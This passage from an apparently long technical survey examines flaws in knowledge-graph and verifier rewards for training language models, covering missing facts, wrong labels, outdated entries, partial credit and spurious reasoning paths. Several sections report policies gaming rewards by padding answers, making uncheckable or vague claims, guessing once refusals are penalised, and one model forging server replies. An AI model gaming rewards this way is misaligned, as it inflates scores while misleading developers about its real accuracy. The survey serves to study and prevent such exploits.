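The gains on UMLS, Kinship and FB15k-237 suggest that false negatives had been holding the agent back. NELL-995 shows almost no overall change, but for relations with several answers, where gaps should matter most, the score was 55.7 with f and 62.1 without it. On WN18RR, f made the results worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have added more noise than information there, since path-based systems tend to outperform models like f on that graph. They also note a puzzle: a different version of f, slightly less accurate by itself, did help. (Their second change, action dropout, deals with spurious paths.)

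The repair's success also depends on the training algorithm. Lin and colleagues used REINFORCE, which scales each update by the reward, so an answer with f = 0.6 gets 60% of the reinforcement of a stored one. GRPO instead compares rewards within a group. If f gives Chemistry 0.6 in the Nobel example, the four rewards become 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are still −1 and +1, the same as without f.

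Under GRPO, the estimate matters when the group also contains a false answer. For example, a group might contain two Physics answers, one Chemistry and one Literature, with f = 0.05 for Literature. Without f, Chemistry and Literature both have an advantage of −1. With f, Physics gets +0.87, Chemistry about −0.16 and Literature about −1.57. The policy therefore learns to prefer Chemistry, which is true, to Literature, which is false, although training still slightly discourages Chemistry.

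### When the policy exploits the estimate

The learned model f brings a new risk because it also gives some reward to wrong answers. Its training data consists of stored facts, so its scores for everything else are extrapolations. If most physicists in a graph were born in a few large cities, f may rate "Paris" as a plausible birthplace for almost any physicist.

Suppose f gives a reward of 0.7 to such a safe guess, while a serious attempt earns 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0.05 otherwise. The attempt earns more on average only if its chance of matching is above about 68%. On harder questions, the policy earns more by always saying "Paris". Freezing f does not prevent this, because its errors remain.

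The walking agent has limited scope for this because it can only stop at entities within two or three steps of its starting point, whereas a language model can name any entity. The drop on WN18RR shows that f can mislead an agent, but noise alone could explain the drop, so it is not evidence of exploitation.

Lin and colleagues call their method reward shaping and cite a classic paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which proved that a certain kind of bonus never changes which policies are best. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, restates the condition. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ must be

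F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score assigned to states and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the values of Φ at the start and the end. If Φ is zero at the end, the total depends only on the starting point, which the policy cannot influence.

The term (1 − R_b)·f does not have this form. The agent receives it for its final answer and nothing later cancels it, so the guarantee does not apply. But a bonus that satisfied the condition could not have repaired the gap, because it would leave the best policy under the lookup reward unchanged, and that policy returns Physics and never Chemistry. Any repair that makes the missing answer worth giving has to change which policy is best, so its safety depends on the accuracy of f.

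Syed's experiments show that the guarantee helps when a graph only supplies hints. An agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, using facts such as (key, opens, door). When Syed replaced these facts with false ones, an agent that received them through a bonus of the guaranteed form learned about as fast as one with no graph. But when facts were missing, a strict filter that blocked any action the graph did not support prevented the agent from doing the task. It blocked 28.6% of the opportunities for essential actions when two of the three necessary facts were present, and 53.3% when only one was.

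### Penalizing only contradictions

Open-world scoring avoids penalizing true claims that the resource doesn't list. In its simplest form, only claims that contradict the resource lower the score. This is fairer when the policy has learned facts that the resource lacks, but it also gives the policy two ways to raise its reward without becoming more accurate.

The policy can switch to claims that the resource can neither confirm nor refute. Suppose a short biography of Marie Curie contains ten claims, of which the graph supports four, contradicts two and has no information on the other four. If the score is the share of claims that the graph does not contradict, the biography scores 0.8. Replacing the two contradicted claims with statements about her favourite music, which the graph does not cover, raises the score to 1 even if those statements are false. Vague statements such as "she led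 a remarkable life" work as well, because hardly anything can contradict them.

The policy can also pad its answer with trivial claims that the resource supports. Adding ten true statements, such as "Paris is a city", to the original biography raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9 while leaving both errors in place. Unlike the first escape, padding also works under closed-world scoring, where the score is the share of claims that the graph supports. The same ten statements raise that score from 0.4 to 0.7.

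### Experiments with factuality rewards

Researchers training language models for factual accuracy have seen versions of both escapes. They checked claims against an encyclopedia or web pages instead of stored triples, but they faced the same choice between the two scoring rules.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. Their program splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the results of a web search. With T for the total number of claims and F for the number supported, the reward is

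F / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is closed-world because an unsupported claim increases T but not F. The second rewards detail, because without it a model could score well by stating very little. The third uses a language model to judge relevance and general quality. This term was added after an early model, asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

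They tested different combinations of the three terms. The figures are averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
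| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail together produced the highest accuracy in the table but also the lowest win rate, 36.9%, and the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant. Including the judge's vote in the reward prevented this until a tenfold increase in λ brought the reward for detail close to the reward for winning the vote. At λ = 0.1, going from 30 to 60 supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, while winning the vote adds 0.1. All of these measurements rely on automatic checkers, and the study had no human evaluation.

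In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an open-world rule. They saved up to ten web pages for each question before training, so the evidence is fixed. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from those pages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

This all-or-nothing rule discourages padding, because every added claim is another chance to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes about 60% of the time and one with thirty claims about 21% of the time. But the rule also favors very short answers. In one test, the model began giving overly short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model had a weight of 0.001. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

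With suitable settings, the share of incorrect claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model had mostly removed errors. Its score on a test of chat quality went from 54.7 to 53.9. The score of a comparison model, rewarded for the percentage of its claims that the pages supported, dropped to 42.2.

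Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the success of their method to judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. When they instead rewarded the percentage of claims that the pages did not contradict, the model exploited the reward with correct but less relevant statements, so the open-world rule alone does not explain this result.

### Refusing and guessing

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao et al., 2025) comes closest to training against a fixed knowledge base. It splits a model's reasoning into small factual claims and checks each one against a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The factual reward is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as 0. The total reward also includes 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for declining to answer or −1 for a wrong answer, plus or minus 1 for format.

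On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training. The model became more cautious, which is useful, and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, but its correct answers stayed at about 1.7%.

In tests that removed parts of the reward, training on format alone gave 74.0% wrong answers. Adding the factual reward without the reward for the final answer raised this to 80.7%, so better-supported reasoning did not lead to fewer wrong answers, possibly because the factual score is 0 when the reasoning contains no claims, and a brief refusal therefore earns nothing from it. Replacing the reward for refusals with a penalty also backfired, ending with 78.7% wrong answers. Refusals rose at first and then fell as the model learned to guess, which Ren and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

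*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a similar check, scoring each sentence of the reasoning by whether the supplied evidence supports it and adding the average to the reward for the final answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding in a related setting, where a model earns points for covering the items on a checklist, by adding a score that requires each part of the answer to be necessary as well as correct. Necessity and relevance depend on the question, so even a complete list of true facts would not show which statements are necessary or relevant. Developers need another way to assess them, and the policy may learn to exploit that too.

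### Choosing a rule for each relation

Closed-world scoring works well where the resource is complete, as in Razniewski and colleagues' example of a company's own database of employees and orders. With a complete resource, it catches false claims that an open-world rule would let through. In a general-purpose graph, it suits single-valued relations such as birthplace much better than open-ended lists such as awards.

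A developer can therefore choose a separate rule for each relation, and some resources contain information that helps with this. Wikidata can record explicitly that a person has no value for a relation. A note that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes would show that a graph with only one is incomplete. A scoring program could then treat any other Nobel Prize for her as unknown until someone added the second, and as false afterwards.

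When nobody knows whether the entries are complete, the choice between treating the policy's unlisted claims as false and letting them pass should depend on how many of them are true. If 90% are true, for example, treating them all as false is usually wrong. A developer can estimate the share by having experts check a sample, but the experts need to check new samples as training proceeds. A rule that penalizes only contradictions does not discourage false claims that cannot be checked against the resource, so the share of unlisted claims that are true can fall during training.

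## Wrong, outdated and coarse entries

A knowledge base with no gaps could still be a poor source of rewards, because some of its entries may be false or out of date, and a scoring rule may give credit for entries too general to be useful. Open-world scoring does not fix these problems, because it only changes how a program treats facts missing from the knowledge base.

The effect of a false entry depends on how often the policy produces the matching answer. If the toy graph gave Marie Curie's birthplace as Lima, hardly any policy would ever output it, so every output would earn 0 and the policy would not change. The entry Paris does more harm because a policy may well produce it, given that she lived and worked there.

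### Errors in question sets

Developers usually train on questions with stored answers, not on raw triples. People or programs write these questions from a graph or database and can add new mistakes as they do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked by hand more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 question sets built on knowledge graphs. They drew 300 pairs from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others. On average, 57% of the pairs had a correct stored answer and a question that made sense.

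| Question set | Graph | Pairs checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Freebase | 60 | 98.7% |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 | 52.0% |
| CWQ | Freebase | 300 | 49.3% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 60 | 45.0% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies | 60 | 20.0% |

Four of these sets use Freebase, but their scores range from 30% to almost 99%. The audit therefore does not measure the accuracy of Freebase, and many of the faults probably arose when people wrote the questions or when the facts changed afterwards. For example, WebQSP stores "2005" as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" The samples are also small, and with 60 pairs, a score of 30% could be off by about 12 points either way.

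Similar problems occur in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The usual reward is 1 if the query returns the same result as a human annotator's query, and 0 otherwise. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used test sets. An AI agent ran trial queries on each database and flagged suspicious items. Two researchers independently reviewed every flagged item, and the full team of four discussed any disagreements. The team then searched other questions about the same databases for the same kinds of error.

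One study found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. The most common cause was that annotators had misunderstood the data or how the tables were organised. In one item they had swapped latitude and longitude, and in another they had read "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12. The counts also include ambiguous questions, so the share of items with a wrong stored query is lower.

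Training data has the same problem. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports that experts who checked about 2,500 randomly chosen training items from BIRD found at least one error in 61.1% of them and corrected the stored query in 52.1%. An AI reviewer was correct for 90.6% of the errors it reported, but it found only 24.5% of the errors, so it could not have replaced the experts.

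Some of these errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn. The SQL keyword DISTINCT removes duplicates, and the annotators often left it out when counting people or things. After training on the uncorrected data, a model used it properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Other stored queries return an empty result, so a policy could earn the full reward on all of those questions with one trivial query that returns nothing. Zhu and Choi rewrote the questions to prevent this.

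### The cost of training on wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 randomly chosen labels from a set that was supposed to be all wrong and found that 8 were right. The labels were answers to maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. They came from one of several studies that had suggested wrong labels do little harm. In that study, a model trained on these labels scored within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers.

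This happened for two reasons. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and the comparison program sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. Missing facts and faulty matching are familiar flaws, but here they misled researchers instead of a policy.

Zhu and Kang then built a set of labels that really were wrong:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
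2. A rule-based program compared each supposedly wrong label with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. The researchers reviewed 100 results by hand, added any error patterns they found to GPT-5's instructions and repeated the check on a new sample.

The final sample of 100 contained no errors, so the true error rate of the GPT-5 check is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The process removed 16.4% of the original labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

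They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO, using groups of 16 outputs. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test, 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Smaller amounts of error also reduced accuracy, by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

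The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the worse run. If test accuracy stands in for the intended reward, this counts as exploitation, because the policy ended up less accurate than it would have been with correct labels.

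Random labels were even more harmful. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising, because a policy should rarely match a random number, and a group with no match produces no update. The rare matches may explain the drop, because a single output rewarded by luck in a group of 16 gets a large advantage, about +3.9.

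Changing the training algorithm did not solve the problem of wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO on data in which half the labels were wrong. None improved accuracy by more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. One of the five, PGFC, was designed to correct for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. But an error rate does not identify which labels are wrong, and PGFC assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a wrong label causes the same error every time its question comes up.

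*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports a milder result for a different kind of error. When researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of questions, a model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A reversed reward rewards every wrong answer to a question, whereas a wrong label rewards one particular answer. That could explain part of the difference, although the experiments also used different models and algorithms. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors tied to particular questions reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, while errors that a policy can trigger at will can make training collapse.

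Rechecking the labels was the remedy that worked. Zhu and Kang took 600 training items from BIRD. One researcher proposed corrections and a second verified them, and together they corrected 372 items (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and separately on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected items raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set that experts had also corrected. PGFC with the original data scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on the corrected items.

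Zhu and Choi, whose group overlaps with Zhu and Kang's, found the same with a larger sample. Training on the original BIRD data lowered the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.6 by 7.0 and 5.0 points on two corrected test sets. Training on the corrected data raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even though the original data had 3.8 times as many items. The experts had also rewritten unclear questions and background notes, so the gain may not come entirely from better stored queries.

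Checking the labels works because it brings in information from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues proved that wrong labels cannot be identified from that record alone. The main drawback is the expert time it takes. In the BIRD project, 16.2% of the first corrections failed the second expert's check, and some items needed four rounds.

### The Gene Ontology as a source of rewards

In biology, the only way to check many predictions is to run a laboratory experiment. Some developers therefore use the Gene Ontology, a curated vocabulary of gene functions with records of which genes perform them, as an approximate source of rewards. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, call this a soft verifier. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and tried three ways of comparing its output with the ontology:

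- how much the wording of the model's gene descriptions overlaps with the stored text,
- what share of the stored keywords appears in the model's reasoning, and
- how probable the model considers the stored text.

The researchers tested the model on whether reducing one gene's activity changes another's, using measurements from four human cell lines rather than the ontology. The ontology reward helped the model find more of the real effects but also led it to predict more effects that did not exist. Training next on experimental data, or on predictions from a model of such data, reduced these false positives. Training with the ontology reward second worked less well, and Istrate and colleagues suggest that knowledge from the ontology can dilute what a model has learned from experiments.

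The answers come from experiments, so wrong entries in the ontology cannot inflate this score. But the test does not show whether wrong entries caused the false alarms. The text comparison could also be at fault, or the records could be correct but irrelevant, since knowing what a gene does may not reveal which other genes will respond when it is turned down. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that approximate rewards can produce an inaccurate model, and describes comparing the model with other language models as a safeguard. A better average score, however, doesn't rule out errors that the model learned from particular entries.

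Other developers choose the entries more carefully or limit what they claim. Arc Institute trains *BioReason-Pro*, which predicts protein functions, against proteins whose Gene Ontology entries come from experiments rather than a program's inference. Arcee AI's *Teaching an Open Model to Do Science* describes a reward that combines F1 on Gene Ontology terms with a measure of how close the predicted terms are to the stored ones in the hierarchy. The company notes that its results show performance under its own scoring programs, not clinical validity.

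### Outdated entries

An outdated entry was once correct. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so a graph copied in 2020 rewards that name and rejects the current one, Astana. If a policy sometimes gives one name and sometimes the other, training moves it towards Nur-Sultan.

Outdated answers are easier for a policy to produce than most other false ones, because language models learn from text written over many years, and much of it states facts that have since changed. Unlike scattered errors, the outdated entries in an old copy of a graph also follow a pattern, because they all date from the same period. If the copy is from 2020, a policy that answers every question as if it were still 2020 earns full reward on those entries and loses none on facts that have not changed.

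Many question sets still in use rely on old data. Zhang and colleagues found that WebQSP still lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduced new training and test questions, but they come from a 2015 copy of Wikidata. An older copy isn't always worse, though. A graph from 2016 would have the right name for Kazakhstan's capital, because the city has since changed its name and changed it back.

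How quickly a copy becomes outdated depends on the relation. Birthplaces don't change, but officeholders do. If a random 20% of the offices in a graph changed hands each year, about two thirds of the officeholder entries (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%) would be out of date after five years. A single figure for the share of outdated entries in the whole graph would hide this difference.

Comparing an old resource with a newer one gives only a rough measure of change. *Facts as Experts* (2020) mapped questions written for Freebase to the more recent Wikidata. It matched 72% of the entities in the questions and 80% of those in the answers, and some questions no longer had an answer in Wikidata. These losses come partly from differences in the graphs' coverage, so they do not show how many facts had changed.

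Adding a date to the question often solves the problem. "What was the capital of Kazakhstan called in 2020?" has a permanent answer, which the old graph contains. This works only if the developer knows the date of the copy and which relations change over time. For other questions about current facts, the developer has to update the entry or remove the question.

### Partial credit for vague answers

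Many medical resources arrange their entries in an "is a" hierarchy, in which each entry is a special case of the one above it. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gives an example from ICD-10-CM, the system of diagnosis codes used in US healthcare. Code M62.8 covers "other specified disorders of muscle", M62.83 below it covers muscle spasm, and M62.830 covers muscle spasm of the back. Only codes at the lowest level are valid for billing.

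When every inexact answer earns 0, a near miss scores the same as a wild guess, so developers sometimes give partial credit for an answer higher up the correct branch. This can make a vague answer safer than a specific one. Suppose the exact code earns 1, the code directly above it earns 0.5 and a wrong code earns 0. If a policy assigns a probability of 100% to a muscle spasm but only 40% to its being in the back, the code for a back spasm earns 0.4 on average, while the general code for muscle spasm earns 0.5.

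| Answer | Reward if it is the back (40%) | Reward if it is elsewhere (60%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M62.830, muscle spasm of back | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| M62.83, muscle spasm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The vague code gets more reward on average, although a hospital could not bill for it. If a vague answer gets a reward of k and a wrong specific answer gets 0, the specific answer has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is greater than k. At k = 0.2, the policy in the example would choose the specific code.

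GRPO creates the same incentive. Suppose four of eight outputs give the vague code and earn 0.5 each, while the other four give specific codes, of which one is right. Each vague answer gets an advantage of about +0.38. The correct specific answer gets +1.89 and the three wrong ones get −1.13 each, so the specific answers average −0.38. The correct code is still reinforced most strongly on this question, but over many similar questions the policy learns to favor vague codes because they earn more reward on average. Every branch of the hierarchy has vague codes, so the policy can do this almost everywhere.

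The incentive to give vague answers disappears if a wrong specific answer keeps the credit for the levels it got right. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025), which trains models to classify patents, scores each level of the category separately and gives finer levels more weight. A model that gets the first two levels right therefore loses nothing by guessing the third, which encourages unsupported detail. An unnecessary guess about a patent may be harmless, but a confident wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment, so a medical reward may need to penalize such errors.

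*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses graded credit to train a model to diagnose rare diseases. Its scoring program maps the model's diagnosis and the reference onto three disease vocabularies, with help from a language model. It gives 1.0 for a full match, 0.85 for a match on the core of the diagnosis and 0.50 for a partial match. If a broad disease name counted as a core match and a wrong subtype scored 0, the model would have to be more than 85% sure of the subtype for naming it to give a higher expected score than the broad name. However, the training method can strengthen updates from diagnoses that get full credit, which favours precise answers.

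In hospital billing, each stay gets one code, which depends on the main diagnosis and on how serious any complications are. One reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives 2 for the correct code and 1.5 if only the main diagnosis is right, so a model that ignores complications can still earn three quarters of the maximum. In an experiment with a reward that gave partial credit, the model chose the right main diagnosis in 52.5% of cases and the right code in 38.5%, so in 14% of cases it had the diagnosis right but the code wrong. Complications may simply be hard to judge, so this gap is not evidence that the model exploited the partial credit.

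A simple way to avoid rewarding vagueness is to count only exact codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) does this by computing F1 between the predicted and reference codes, so the vague code M62.83 gets no credit when the reference is M62.830. But when the reference is too general, exact matching also gives no credit to a correct answer that is more precise. If a graph gave Marie Curie's birthplace as Poland, the answer "Warsaw" would score 0.

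Exact matching also relies on the accuracy of the people who chose the reference codes. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) cites a review in which the accuracy of manual coding in the UK ranged from 50% to 98%.

### Tests that share the resource's errors

A test set made from the same resource as the rewards cannot reveal that resource's errors, because it counts them as correct. Suppose 10% of the test answers are wrong, and the model gets 80% of the other questions right throughout training. On the questions with wrong test answers, training raises the share of responses that match the stored answer from 20% to 70% and lowers the share that give the true answer from 60% to 20%. Measured accuracy then rises from 74% to 79%, while true accuracy falls from 78% to 74%.

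| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% |
| True accuracy | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% |

The test score rises by 5 points even though the model has become 4 points less accurate. Using different questions for training and testing does not prevent this if both sets contain the same kinds of error.

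Jin and Zhu found a small example when they reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from BIRD and corrected 48 of them. On the corrected set, the score of SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. In three cases, correcting only the stored query changed the model's grade from right to wrong, and in two of those the model had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had. The score of another system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, largely because the original test had rejected its correct queries.

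High scores on flawed question sets deserve similar caution. KG-R1, the model that learned to forge server replies under PPO, scored 82.75% on WebQSP in its normal version. Zhang and colleagues found that only 52% of the WebQSP question-answer pairs they sampled were sound. If that share holds across WebQSP, then for at least 31% of the questions, KG-R1 matched the stored answer even though the pair was faulty. Some of those answers may still be true, because the audit also counted unclear questions and incomplete answers as faults.

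Test sets can also hide gaps in a graph. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) notes that the makers of WebQSP dropped any question they could not answer with a Freebase query. A model can therefore do well on the set even if Freebase lacks much of what users want to know. According to Lan and colleagues, research on answering questions from knowledge bases generally assumes that the correct answer can be derived from them.

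Automatic verification often fails to catch false entries in the knowledge base. Zhang and colleagues built their own question set from Wikidata and kept a question only if a database query returned the proposed answer. This catches mistakes by the language model that wrote the question, but a question based on a false Wikidata entry would still pass. The researchers also inspected 300 questions by hand and judged 96% to be accurate.

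*TrustMed-RL* uses one scoring procedure for both the training reward and the final evaluation, so a mistake in how the procedure matches disease names could raise both. Physicians reviewed 200 cases that the procedure had accepted and rated 83% of them highly for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. The review included no rejected cases, so it could not show how many correct diagnoses the procedure had rejected.

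A second knowledge base is not always an independent check. Lan and colleagues note that Freebase and YAGO took facts from Wikipedia, so an error there could have reached both. The corrected BIRD questions and the gene measurements are stronger tests because their answers come from expert review or experiment rather than from the resource that supplied the rewards.

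## Right answers reached by wrong routes

A lookup reward checks only the final answer, so it can reward bad reasoning even when the knowledge base is complete and accurate. Suppose a policy has to give Pierre Curie's birthplace. It finds that he worked at the University of Paris, which is in Paris, and answers Paris. The answer is right, but the policy followed a spurious path to it. Many people work far from where they were born, so a person's workplace is poor evidence of their birthplace.

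The same path gives the wrong answer for Marie Curie, but it still earns the full reward because the toy graph's false entry for her matches that answer. With a correct entry, hers would have been the one case that counted against the path.

### Why training reinforces wrong routes

Training applies the final reward to every step. REINFORCE scales each step's update by that reward, and GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If the policy is asked for Pierre Curie's birthplace and reaches Paris by looking up his workplace, training makes it more likely to look up the workplace for the next birthplace question.

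An agent that explores a graph at random will also probably find a spurious path before a sound one, because spurious paths usually outnumber sound ones, especially around entities with many links. It then follows that path more often and explores the alternatives less. Lin and colleagues illustrate such a path with a graph in which a made-up "endorsed by" link leads from Barack Obama to John McCain, his opponent for president. The path continues to the United States, McCain's home, and then to Hawaii, one of its states. It ends at Obama's true birthplace without containing any information about his birth.

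*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) shows that the expected update towards a rewarded route is proportional to how often the policy already takes it. If a spurious route is 100 times as likely as the correct one, about 99% of the update goes to the spurious route, even though both earn the same reward. Short routes have a similar advantage because an untrained policy is more likely to take them. With ten equally likely options at each step, it takes a given two-step route 1% of the time and a given four-step route 0.01% of the time.

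GRPO has the same problem. Suppose a policy takes the spurious route in 10% of its outputs and the sound one in 0.1%. A group of 64 outputs then contains on average 6.4 spurious successes and 0.064 sound ones. Once every output in a group gives the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes which route the policy takes.

Training on many questions works against spurious routes. Guu and colleagues point out that the correct reading of a phrase is the same in every example, while the lucky misreadings vary, so their effects may cancel out. A spurious route is therefore most likely to survive if it works for a whole class of questions. Inferring birthplace from workplace is such a route, because many people work where they were born.

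### Measuring how spurious a path is

Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure called path spuriousness (PS). It keeps the starting entity and the sequence of relations, and finds every other place in the graph where that sequence leads:

PS = 1 − (number of such paths that end at a stored answer) / (number of all such paths)

Both counts include the original path. In the example, a student named Tom attended MIT and a high school, and the graph contains three paths from Tom to MIT.

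| Route to MIT | Where the same relations lead | PS |
|---|---|---|
| One of Tom's teachers works there | MIT and the high school, both stored answers | 1 − 2/2 = 0 |
| One of Tom's friends studied there | MIT and Stanford | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Someone born in Tom's country visited it | MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |

The ranking is sensible, but the measure relies on the graph being complete. If the graph did not list Tom's high school, the teacher route would score 1/2, the same as the friend route. Wrong entries also distort the measure. In the toy graph, the workplace route from Marie Curie leads only to Paris, which is wrongly stored as her birthplace, so the route's spuriousness is 0. Correcting her birthplace to Warsaw would raise that score to 1, but the same route from Pierre Curie would still score 0, because the measure is calculated separately for each starting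 entity.

Jiang and colleagues built two rewards on this measure. Both start from R_s, the reward that Lin and colleagues designed to estimate missing facts. The reasonableness of a path, R_r, is the average of R_s over all the places where its relations lead. If Tom's high school were missing from the graph but the estimate for it were 0.6, the teacher route would have a reasonableness of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The two rewards are

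R_min = min(R_s, R_r)

R_sum = α·R_r + (1 − α)·R_s

R_min penalizes a spurious path but doesn't let a sound path make up for a wrong answer. In R_sum, the weight α shrinks during training, so the agent first learns to find reasonable paths and then focuses on accuracy.

Each cell in the table below gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, followed by the average reasonableness of the paths (1 − PS), both multiplied by 100.

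| Graph | R_s only | R_min | R_sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS extract | 94.2 / 65.3 | 93.2 / 87.3 | 94.6 / 71.3 |
| Kinship | 86.8 / 48.4 | 85.0 / 74.4 | 86.9 / 53.7 |
| FB15k-237 | 40.7 / 50.6 | 39.5 / 64.1 | 40.9 / 58.4 |
| WN18RR | 45.1 / 73.9 | 45.1 / 81.9 | 46.8 / 81.4 |
| NELL-995 | 71.9 / 79.1 | 73.5 / 81.5 | 71.4 / 78.1 |

R_min produced much more reasonable paths on the three densest graphs but lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some true answers are exceptions that no sound rule would reach. For example, the rule that metals are solid fails for mercury, which is a liquid. Reasonableness changed little on NELL-995, probably because the graph is so sparse that most paths have few others to compare with.

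These gains result partly from the design, since the new rewards are based on the same quantity that the test measures. To check the measure, Jiang and colleagues ran AMIE+, a program that finds logical rules in a graph, and it scored higher on reasonableness than every reinforcement learning system. That check is weak, because rule-finding programs also rank rules higher when they usually lead to stored facts.

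The training curves are better evidence that rewarding the final answer reinforces wrong routes. With R_s alone, reasonableness fell early in training while accuracy rose, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship.

### Blocking the familiar route

Lin and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, *action dropout*. At each step of training, the program hides a random selection of the links from the agent's current position. If it hides the link to Pierre Curie's workplace, the agent has to try another link and may find a better path. The reward stays the same, so a spurious path still earns 1 whenever the agent takes it.

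Removing action dropout lowered the mean reciprocal rank on all five graphs, by 11.7 points on UMLS, 9.6 on Kinship, 7.2 on FB15k-237, 4.7 on WN18RR and 2.7 on NELL-995. On every graph, this hurt performance more than removing the estimate of missing facts.

Those scores don't measure whether the paths are sound. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, MINERVA, which has neither action dropout nor the estimate, found more reasonable paths than Lin and colleagues' system on four of the five graphs (57.5 against 50.6 on FB15k-237, for example). The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Still, it gives no sign that dropout leads to sounder paths, even though dropout clearly helps the agent find right answers.

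### What people find when they read the paths

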